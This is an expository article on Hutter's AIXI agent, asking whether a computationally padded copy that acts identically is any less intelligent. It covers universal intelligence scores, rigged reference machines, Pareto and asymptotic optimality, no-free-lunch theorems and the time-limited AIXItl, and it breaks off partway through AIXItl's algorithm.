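# Can two programs that behave identically differ in general intelligence? AIXI and its computationally padded variants

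## AIXI, its padded variants and what "better" could mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows almost nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a formal account of what a maximally intelligent agent would do if computing power were unlimited. It combines two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data, and sequential decision theory specifies the best course of action given those probabilities. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

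AIXI's definition specifies which action follows which experience, but not how a machine should compute that action. If a program acts exactly as AIXI does, inserting a long stretch of pointless arithmetic before every action gives a second program that makes the same choices and collects the same rewards but does more computation. Whether the original is more intelligent depends on whether intelligence is a property of the choices or of the procedure that produces them, and on what "better" means for two agents that act alike.

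### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment, which is whatever receives the actions, then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. Rewards can be sparse. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over its lifetime of $m$ cycles.

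Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes observations and rewards on another. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. In each cycle, the agent writes an action, then the environment reads it and writes a response, then the agent reads the response. The shared tapes don't record how many steps the agent spends on its private tape between reading a response and writing its next action. Time in this model is the number of cycles, and the environment does not change until the next action arrives.

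A policy gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it as a function from histories to actions. A program is a procedure that computes a policy. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, as sorting shows. Insertion sort takes the numbers on a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Both return the same sorted list for every input, but on 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000.

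The literature does not always distinguish an agent's Turing machine from the function it computes. Hutter's 2003 exposition uses the letter $p$ for both and calls the machine itself the agent's policy. This is harmless for most purposes, since Hutter's theorems concern rewards, which depend only on the function. But a program and its padded copy compute the same function, so using one term for both machine and function would hide the difference in dispute.

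### Simplicity and the reference machine

AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It considers every computable one and gives the simpler ones more weight, so it needs a measure of simplicity that applies to anything a computer can produce. That measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

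Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Choosing the reference machine $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language, and a string that takes few bits to describe in one language may take more in another. For Kolmogorov complexity, a program can include a translator from one language to the other, so changing the machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that no comparable invariance theorem is known for AIXI, and that an unlucky or adversarial choice of reference machine can make it misbehave drastically.

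Solomonoff defined a prior probability that favors simple strings. The reference machine is given random coin flips as its program, so a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with it, which is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ that produce such an output. The shortest of these programs contributes the most. Predictions from this prior approach the true probabilities whenever those are computable, and the total error is smaller when the true source is simpler.

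The prior weights programs by their length and ignores their running time, so an environment that would take a century to simulate gets the same weight as an equally short one that runs in a moment. These programs are hypotheses about the environment. The prior doesn't depend on the length or speed of the agent's own program, so padding the agent doesn't change it.

### AIXI's choice of action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. In cycle $k$ the agent takes the action

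$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \, [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that describes an environment. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it produces a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all such programs whose output matches both what the agent has already experienced and one particular imagined future. Programs that contradict the past drop out, and the agent learns only through this elimination. The square bracket holds the total reward in that imagined future, from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.

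The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs represent planning over future cycles, in which the agent acts and the environment responds in turn. The formula takes a maximum over actions because the agent will choose the best one available at each cycle. Since the agent cannot choose what the environment returns, the formula takes a weighted sum over all possible observations and rewards. Finally, $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest value.

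Suppose one cycle remains and only two environment programs fit the history, A with 10 bits and B with 12. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the weights of A and B are in the ratio 4 to 1. Moving left earns a reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, while moving right earns nothing in A and 3 in B. Left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI moves left. On another reference machine, B might take 11 bits while A still takes 10. The ratio is then 2 to 1, left scores 2, right scores 3, and AIXI moves right. There is therefore one AIXI for each reference machine, and any comparison between AIXI and a padded copy must use the same machine for both.

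### Building the padded variant

A padded variant is a program that computes the same policy as another program but adds steps that never affect its actions. Given a program for AIXI's policy, the construction has three steps in each cycle:

1. Compute the action from the history, exactly as the original program does.
2. Run $n$ useless steps, for instance by counting from 1 to $n$ on a spare part of the work tape and then erasing the count.
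3. Output the action.

The two programs behave alike in every cycle. They start with the same empty history, so they output the same first action. The environment then returns the same response to both, or the same probabilities of responses if it is random. The histories still agree, so the next actions do too. The argument relies on the turn-taking protocol, in which the environment receives only the action, not the computation that produced it.

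Padded AIXI is a constructed example, but it uses a standard technique from the theory of computation. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, and padding is the usual way to prove this. ProofWiki's *Infinitely Many Programs for URM Computable Function* gives the construction for register machines, a simple model of a computer whose programs are numbered lists of instructions. Put $n$ copies of the instruction "copy register 1 into register 1" at the front of a program, and raise the target of every jump by $n$ so that it still leads to the same instruction. The new program computes the same function, and each $n$ gives a different program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* pads a definition with terms that add a number and then subtract it. The Institute for Logic, Language and Computation's *Problem Set 4* (2005) includes the result as an exercise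 called "The Padding Lemma". A computable policy is a computable function from histories to actions, so it too has infinitely many programs.

Programs that behave identically can differ in length and speed, and either can change without the other. In the register-machine construction, each extra line adds one step. But a counting loop of a few dozen symbols can waste $10^{100}$ steps, and instructions that the program never reaches make it longer without slowing it down. The question about AIXI concerns wasted steps.

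It is also far easier to build a padded variant than to recognise one. Someone who pads a program knows that the policy is unchanged, because the construction guarantees it. But by Rice's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves in the same entry, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a given function, so there is no general method for establishing that two unfamiliar programs always act alike.

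Three kinds of padding need separate names, because the amount of padding will matter later. Before padding, a program might need $1{,}000 \times k$ steps in cycle $k$, because its history gets longer. Constant padding adds the same number of steps in every cycle. Padding by a fixed factor multiplies the original running time, say by ten. Unbounded padding adds a number of steps that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the original running time.

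| Cycle | Original program | Constant padding (1,000,000 more steps) | Fixed factor (10 times) | Unbounded padding ($2^k$ more steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 100,000 | 11,024 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,050,000 | 500,000 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | about $10^{301}$ |

In cycle 10, the unbounded padding adds the fewest steps of the three. By cycle 100 it adds about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years on a machine that runs a billion steps per second. The constant padding matters less as the cycles go on. It multiplies the number of steps in cycle 10 by about a hundred, but only doubles the number in cycle 1,000. All three padded programs still compute the original policy, because each delay is finite. A program whose useless steps never ended would output no action, so it would not be a padded variant.

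### AIXI is not computable

The construction started from "a program for AIXI's policy", but no such program exists on an ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter prove this for every reference machine. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Then one could write an environment that contains a copy of that program. It gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight $w$. As AIXI follows its policy, it learns to predict the resulting rewards, and its expected value falls towards 0 and eventually below $w$. But deviating would have an expected value of at least $w$, because this environment alone contributes that much. The policy therefore does not maximise expected reward, so the supposed program does not compute AIXI's policy.

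Some uncomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right value, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Such a program is an anytime algorithm, so a user can stop it at any moment and take the current guess. Hutter long placed AIXI in this class, calling it "only asymptotically computable" in his 2003 exposition and describing its actions as "limit-computable" in his 2012 overview. But in a 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter found that AIXI is not even limit computable by default.

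They give two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, either choice is fine, but it is hard to establish that they are tied, because the action that looks better may keep changing forever as the estimates improve. The second reason applies when AIXI has an infinite lifetime and discounts later rewards. Some environment programs stop producing output at some point, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition of value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, and determining which futures do so is harder than approximating a sum. Under this definition, if one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues without further reward, the agent chooses the tiny reward.

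The theorem that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the infinite-lifetime agent under the original definition of value, and only on some reference machines. For AIXI with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove an upper bound one level above the limit-computable functions and leave its exact position open. They also show that a limit-computable version exists, even for an infinite lifetime, if value counts all rewards received and the agent may fall short of the optimum by a small margin, which can shrink towards zero over time. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates both the negative result and the limit-computable alternative.

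A program can, however, match AIXI exactly over a single, fixed lifetime. With two possible actions, two possible responses and a life of ten cycles, an agent can face only 349,525 different histories, so a finite table could list AIXI's action for each. A program that consults this table exists, and so do its padded variants. But no algorithm can take any lifetime $m$ and produce the corresponding table.

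Padding AIXI generally requires a machine with an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves in one step a class of problems no algorithm can solve. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program ever halts. It is enough for a finite-lifetime agent that is allowed to be slightly suboptimal. A stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that have a halting oracle themselves, is enough to compute the exact finite-lifetime policy. On a machine with an oracle, we can count steps, add useless ones and compare the results as before.

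An anytime algorithm for a near-optimal AIXI is a poor substitute here because padding can change its actions. It has no final answer, only successive guesses, and useless steps delay them, so a user who stops the padded and unpadded versions at the same moment may get different actions. The concrete case is padded AIXItl. AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only candidate programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per action. The padded version can also run, in principle, on an ordinary computer.

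### Three senses of "better"

One agent could be better than another in the sense that it obtains more reward. The unpadded program and its padded copy then tie in every environment that fits the turn-taking model, whether the padding adds one computation step or $10^{301}$. Hutter's claims that AIXI is optimal use this sense of "better". He calls a universal agent optimal if no program can learn significantly faster, but he measures speed in interaction cycles, and padding doesn't add any.

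A program may also be better than another because it takes the same actions with less computation. In this sense the unpadded program is better, because the padded one does all of the same work and more. Other programs that share a policy can't always be ranked this way, because each may need less computation on some inputs. To sort 1,000 numbers that are already in order, insertion sort needs 999 comparisons and merge sort about 4,900, but merge sort needs fewer if the numbers are in reverse order. This sense of "better" doesn't apply to programs with different policies, because their actions differ.

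A third meaning of "better" is earning more reward within a fixed computation budget, which combines the other two. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps to produce each action, and a default action replaces any answer that comes late. If a program always needs 800 steps, a copy padded with 100 useless steps earns exactly as much as the original. With 300 useless steps, the copy misses every deadline and earns whatever the default action earns. If the budget is cut to 600 steps, the original misses every deadline too, and a program that needs 500 steps may beat them both despite following a worse policy. This kind of ranking depends on the machine and the deadline as well as the program, and changing the deadline can reverse it.

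## Scores that look only at behaviour

An agent's reward depends on its environment, so comparing agents by reward requires combining each agent's results across environments into a single number. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviews definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research and condenses them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It formalises this ability as the universal intelligence score, which adds up the reward a policy can expect in every computable environment and gives simpler environments more weight.

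### The value of a policy in one environment

Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a policy and leave open how it arrives at its actions. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect there:

$$V^\pi_\mu := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \leq 1$$

The symbol $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the average over all histories that the policy and environment can produce together, weighted by probability.

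Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess in round $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$, so that the total never exceeds 1. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a policy that always guesses 1 has a value of 1/2, and one that always guesses 0 has a value of 1/4. A third policy, which guesses 1 in the first round and then repeats the previous result, has a value of 7/16, slightly below that of always guessing 1. If the coins always land heads, the ranking of these two policies reverses, because always guessing 1 gets nothing, while the policy that copies the last result is wrong only in the first round and gets 1/2.

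Which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count relative to early ones. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second draws level after 640 cycles and is ahead from then on. Legg and Hutter build the weighting of early and late rewards into the environment by limiting its total reward to 1. Other versions of the score don't limit the total but multiply later rewards by a shrinking discount factor.

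### Weights and the sum

The environments form an infinite list, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give each environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has about a millionth. The weights of all environments together add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence score of a policy is then

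$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^\pi_\mu$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit.

The weights measure an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to give higher scores to agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

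They checked the formula against a series of agents. A policy that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is a single environment with a small weight. A simple learner that usually takes whichever action has brought the most reward after the current observation should score higher than both. Remembering one more cycle helps in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. Planning two cycles ahead helps on a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down afterwards brings a large one. An agent that always climbs and slides gets more than five times as much reward as one that always rests at the bottom. The score can separate all these agents because their policies differ.

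### Why padding leaves the score unchanged

Let $p$ be a program and $p'$ a padded variant of it. Two lines show that their scores are equal:

1. Both programs compute the same policy $\pi$, and the environment waits for each action, so every history has the same probability with $p$ as with $p'$, and both programs have the value $V^\pi_\mu$ in every environment $\mu$.
2. Multiplying equal values by equal weights and adding them up gives equal sums, so both programs score $\Upsilon(\pi)$.

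The proof applies whether or not an ordinary computer can compute the policy. It covers AIXI and padded AIXI on a machine with an oracle, and AIXItl and its padded variants on an ordinary computer. The proof's first line holds only if the environment waits for the agent to act.

Suppose there are only two environments, A with a weight of 1/2 and B with a weight of 1/4. A program has an expected reward of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so its score is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.55. A padded variant that runs a million useless steps before each action has the same expected rewards, so it also scores 0.55. Another program with a different policy has expected rewards of 0.6 in A and 0.9 in B, and scores 0.525. On another reference machine, B might have the shorter description, and the two weights would then be swapped.

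| Program | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Padded variant | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Rival policy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.60 |

Swapping the weights gives the rival the higher score, but the original and its padded variant still tie. They would tie under any weights, because they earn the same rewards in every environment.

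### AIXI has the highest score by construction

A padded variant can't score higher than AIXI. A program with a different policy might, but only if AIXI and the score use different weights. The score is a policy's expected reward when the environment is picked at random according to the score's weights. If AIXI uses the same weights, it chooses its actions to maximise this expectation, so other policies can at most equal its score. Some do, because AIXI may break ties between equally good actions either way.

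This argument holds only if the agent and the score give environments exactly the same weights. The one-line definition of AIXI sums over every program that produces an environment, whereas $2^{-K(\mu)}$ uses only the shortest. Leike and Hutter note that the two weightings are equivalent but not necessarily equal. The agent and the score must also weigh early rewards against late ones in the same way.

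Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore weak evidence that it is intelligent in the everyday sense. The case for the score has to rest on its agreement with informal definitions of intelligence and on its sensible ranking of simpler agents.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, restates the result in the same terms. It describes AIXI as the upper end of a continuum of machine intelligence and as the agent that maximises the score by definition. It adds that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the simplicity weights.

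Legg and Hutter give an example of how a poorer policy can win in a single case. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent player still gets the higher score overall, because games in which the pattern continues are simpler and so have more weight.

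For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised learning algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. As the benchmark widens towards all computable tasks, AIXI must eventually outperform it, provided both have learned from the same data. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method. If the network has already been trained, AIXI should be given the same training data before the two are compared.

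### Without weights, every policy is optimal

AIXI's lead depends on the weights, but policies can also be compared without weights, using Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, as long as the set of environments includes all the computable ones.

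Their proof starts by supposing that a policy $\tilde\pi$ beats a policy $\pi$ in this sense. The two must then act differently after some history that both can reach. The proof constructs an environment that first reproduces this history. If the agent next does what $\pi$ would do, it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and otherwise it receives 0 each time. In this environment $\pi$ earns more than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the supposition. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it only has to contain one finite history and one action.

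A policy that never does anything is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Considering only environments with finitely many states doesn't help, because the protecting environment has finitely many states too. Pareto optimality can't rank AIXI above any other policy, so a ranking has to use weights.

### Rigging the reference machine

The reference machine determines the weights, and Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how far the choice of machine can distort them. For any environment, one can build a universal machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires programs for all other environments to begin with a long string of zeros. Eleven zeros add eleven bits to each of those programs, so the other environments together have a weight below 0.001, while the chosen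 environment has a weight of 1/2. An agent's score on this machine is about half its reward in that one environment.

Hibbard combined this machine with an environment designed to punish AIXI. The environment contains a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviour in the first $n$ cycles. In each of those cycles, it gives a reward of 0 if the agent acts as AIXI would, while a rival policy receives 1. If the first $n$ cycles account for 99% of the possible reward, AIXI receives at most 0.01 in this environment and scores at most 0.006 on the rigged machine, while the rival scores at least 0.495. This is consistent with AIXI's maximal score because this AIXI uses the original machine's weights. An AIXI built on the rigged machine would account for the punishment and avoid it.

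In Leike and Hutter's environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and some other policy scores at least 0.99. A padded copy of AIXI gets the same rewards as AIXI in both constructions, because the rewards depend only on the actions.

Rigging the weights inside the agent has the opposite effect. AIXI then misbehaves even if the score uses an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the weights that cause this a dogmatic prior, and the construction has four steps:

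1. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows this policy, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome "hell".
3. Give this environment 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture.
4. Let AIXI maximise expected reward with these weights.

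As long as AIXI follows the chosen policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can reduce its belief in the threat. Deviating can earn reward only if the threat is unreal, which has probability 1/101, so the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099. If doing nothing is worth 0.02, AIXI keeps doing nothing, even when another action would actually earn the maximum. It deviates only when the value it expects from the chosen policy becomes extremely low.

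In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the chosen policy might predict only every third bit correctly. AIXI would then receive an average reward of 1/3 per cycle, less than the 1/2 it could expect from guessing at random. The threat of future punishment does not affect AIXI if it maximises only the next reward.

Leike and Hutter can push AIXI's score as close to the minimum as they like by making AIXI imitate a policy with a very low score. The minimum is slightly above zero because some environments give high reward whatever the agent does. They also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

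How much these results matter depends on whether rigged machines can be ruled out in a principled way. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, but gave no proof. One proposal is to accept only machines for which short programs can translate to and from an ordinary programming language. But the dogmatic machine above could pass this test if its chosen policy is simple, because running an ordinary program on it takes only about seven extra bits and the translation the other way is also short. Leike and Hutter also point out that any limit on translator length presupposes an ordinary language to measure from. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though they note that theorists often treat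 it as irrelevant in the limit.

Stuart Armstrong brought the result to a wider audience in a LessWrong post, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, which used an example with a heaven and a hell. One commenter objected that AIXI would soon learn from its rewards that it was not in hell, and suggested a stronger case in which AIXI expects hell unless it keeps printing "I am stupid", and so never tests the threat. Another participant proposed a training phase in which an operator forces the agent to try other actions. This would remove the threats attached to those actions, but not beliefs about actions that nobody dares to test, such as an initial conviction that destroying the sun would bring great rewards. The participants also suspected that a standard language such as C++ would avoid the problem, though nobody offered a proof.

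### Optimality in the long run

Another way to avoid the weights is to require good performance in every environment, but only eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this requirement. Write $V^*_\mu$ for the highest value that any policy could still achieve from the current history onwards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between $V^*_\mu$ and its own value shrinks to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all cycles so far shrinks to zero:

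$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu \right]_t = 0$$

Under the weak version, an agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discounting of later rewards is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments. Suppose that in one environment going up always pays 1/2 and going down always pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop going down for long stretches. A second environment looks the same until the agent has gone down for long enough, after which every further step down pays 1. The agent never finds this out, so its value there remains at least 1/4 below the best possible.

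A computable policy can't even be weakly optimal in this setting. An environment can contain a copy of the agent's program and give reward only when the agent's action differs from the one the program outputs, so the agent never gets any reward. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses a similar environment.

Lattimore and Hutter found an uncomputable policy that is weakly optimal when the agent discounts later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. The policy goes through a list of environments, adopts the first one that fits its history and usually acts as if that environment were real. It also explores at random, in bursts that become rarer but longer. No weakly optimal policy, computable or not, exists for some other kinds of discounting, such as one under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

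AIXI is not weakly optimal either, contrary to Hutter's conjecture. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring, as does every agent that plans with fixed initial weights in this way. Tor Lattimore later added bursts of exploration to an AIXI-like agent. The result, BayesExp, is weakly optimal whatever the reference machine. BayesExp beats AIXI by this criterion, although AIXI has the higher universal intelligence score if the score uses AIXI's own weights.

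Weak optimality is a doubtful standard. An agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. Leike and Hutter also object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it predicts that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Both versions of asymptotic optimality measure time in cycles rather than computation steps, so a padded BayesExp meets them exactly as well as the original.

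### No-free-lunch theorems

If every policy does well somewhere and badly elsewhere, perhaps all policies are equally good on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem of this kind in 1997, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, because an algorithm's good performance on some problems is offset by bad performance on others.

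Hibbard proved a version for interactive agents. His environments have finitely many states and never return to an earlier state, and those with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent reaches that state in the same way in both environments and visits it at most once, so it can't use the reward it gets there on a later visit. Every possible reward is therefore equally likely in every cycle, whatever the agent does.

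If all environments have equal weight, past experience is no guide to the future. Suppose an agent goes left in its first cycle and receives a reward of 1. Among the environments that fit this experience, as many give 0 for going left again as give 1, so repeating a successful action is no better than switching. Simplicity weights favour "left always gives 1" over "left gives 1 in the first cycle only", because it has a shorter description on an ordinary machine, so repeating the action is better. The theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not apply to the universal intelligence score, which uses simplicity weights.

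Even with simplicity weights, all policies can have the same score. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that produces this tie for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. With two possible actions, every program for this machine begins with $m$ extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other in one cycle. All patterns of swaps have the same weight, so both actions lead to the same mixture of rewards. They call the resulting weighting an indifference prior, and every policy is optimal under it. But the machine is unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, and the tie is no longer guaranteed if the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles.

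Hibbard concluded that a useful score needs weights that allow agents to predict the future from the past and don't let a single environment dominate. He suggested using short programs as the environments, written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and with upper and lower limits on length. He also questioned whether simple environments should count most. Environments are test questions for the agent, and longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight.

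### Which ties are permanent

Two policies may have equal scores under only some choices of weights, or under all of them. If two policies without randomness act differently after a history that both can reach, the environment that Leike and Hutter used in their argument against Pareto optimality gives one of them more reward than the other. Their scores then differ on a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight. If the policies agree on every history they can reach, they receive the same reward in every environment, so their scores are equal whatever the weights.

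A program and its padded variant always belong to the second group, as do two programs that differ only in what they would do after a mistake neither ever makes. A score could rank the unpadded program higher only if it included a term for the computation itself, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out, or used environments that respond to that computation.

Policies that act differently can still have almost the same score. Leike and Hutter show that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by copying its actions for long enough. If each cycle counts 5% less than the one before, 90 cycles of copying bring the score within 0.01 of AIXI's, even if the policy then repeats a single action forever. With two possible actions and two possible responses, a table for those cycles would have about $5 \times 10^{53}$ entries. This table would score almost as high as AIXI,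 although it does no learning or planning.

Even large differences in score may be hard to establish in practice, because the score is not computable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random environment programs, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. If such a test always waits for the agent's answer, a padded program takes longer to finish but gets the same result as the original in every environment. But two unfamiliar programs that tie in every environment tested may still have different policies, and could get different results in an untested one.

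## What a time limit changes: AIXItl

The universal intelligence score puts no limit on how long an agent may compute before it acts. Any real computer imposes a limit, so Hutter asked which agent is the most intelligent if every program may take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Ideally, this agent would itself run within $t$ steps and do at least as well as all the others, but Hutter allows that no such program may exist. He instead constructed AIXItl, which matches or beats a large class of time-limited programs in a sense defined below, but is far slower than any of them.

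### Limiting agents instead of environments

One way to make AIXI computable is to have it consider only environment programs of length at most $l$ that run within $t$ steps. A computer can then add up their weights, because there are finitely many of them. Hutter examined this version first and found two faults. The agent still has to plan by going through every possible future, and there are already about a million of these with two actions, two responses and ten cycles. It is also guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan in the same exhaustive way. In chess, these are players that examine every line of play, and Hutter notes that they are very poor when given only a reasonable amount of time.

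AIXItl applies its limits to complete agent programs, which receive the history and may choose an action by any method. These candidates include a chess program with a clever way of judging positions and a program that always does nothing. Candidates can keep intermediate results on their work tapes between cycles, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting agent does without this. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the candidates and takes the action of the best one.

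Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, describes AIXItl as the version that limits environment programs, a version Hutter had set aside. Katayama's alternative needs neither a length limit nor a timeout, because it describes environments in a language in which every program finishes. It calculates the value of each action digit by digit and stops once one action is ahead, so it skips environment programs that can't affect the choice. Tiny random changes to the weights prevent exact ties, and Katayama proves that the agent can then compute its action with probability 1. But the proof puts no limit on the number of steps, so "more powerful" refers to the range of environments. Katayama expects the agent to beat AIXItl under a deadline too, but does not prove it.

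### Claims that need a proof

AIXItl needs a way to tell which candidate is best. The natural measure is the reward that a candidate can expect from the present cycle onwards, averaged over environments with AIXI's weights. This quantity is uncomputable, so AIXItl requires each candidate $p$ to output two things in cycle $k$: an action and a claim $w_k$ about its own expected reward. A bad program could win by making enormous claims. AIXItl therefore admits only programs that provably never overstate their expected reward. Hutter calls a program a valid approximation if

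$$w_k \leq V^p_k(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h,$$

where $V^p_k(h)$ is the weighted reward that $p$ can expect after history $h$. Rewards in this construction are never negative, so a program that always claims 0 is valid. AIXItl follows it only if no other candidate claims more.

Valid programs can also make high claims. The uncomputable value is a sum of nonnegative contributions from environment programs. A candidate can add up the contributions it finds in a limited number of steps and claim the total. This claim can't be too high, because the contributions it missed can't lower the sum. With enough steps, such claims can come as close as desired to the highest value any policy could achieve. Another kind of candidate checks its claim in every cycle and replaces it with 0 if the check fails. This kind is easy to prove valid, because the proof only has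 to show that the check works.

A proof can also replace a long computation. The environment programs with the most weight are short, but they may be slow. If a longer program does the same thing quickly, and a proof shows that the two are equivalent, a candidate can count the full weight of the short program without running it. Hutter mentions computing the digits of π as an example of a task with both short, slow programs and long, fast ones.

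### The algorithm and its cost

AIXItl has three settings: the length limit $l$, the time limit $t$ and a limit $l_P$ on the length of proofs. Before the first cycle, it prepares its candidates:

1. Generate every binary string of length $l_P$ and check whether it encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$.
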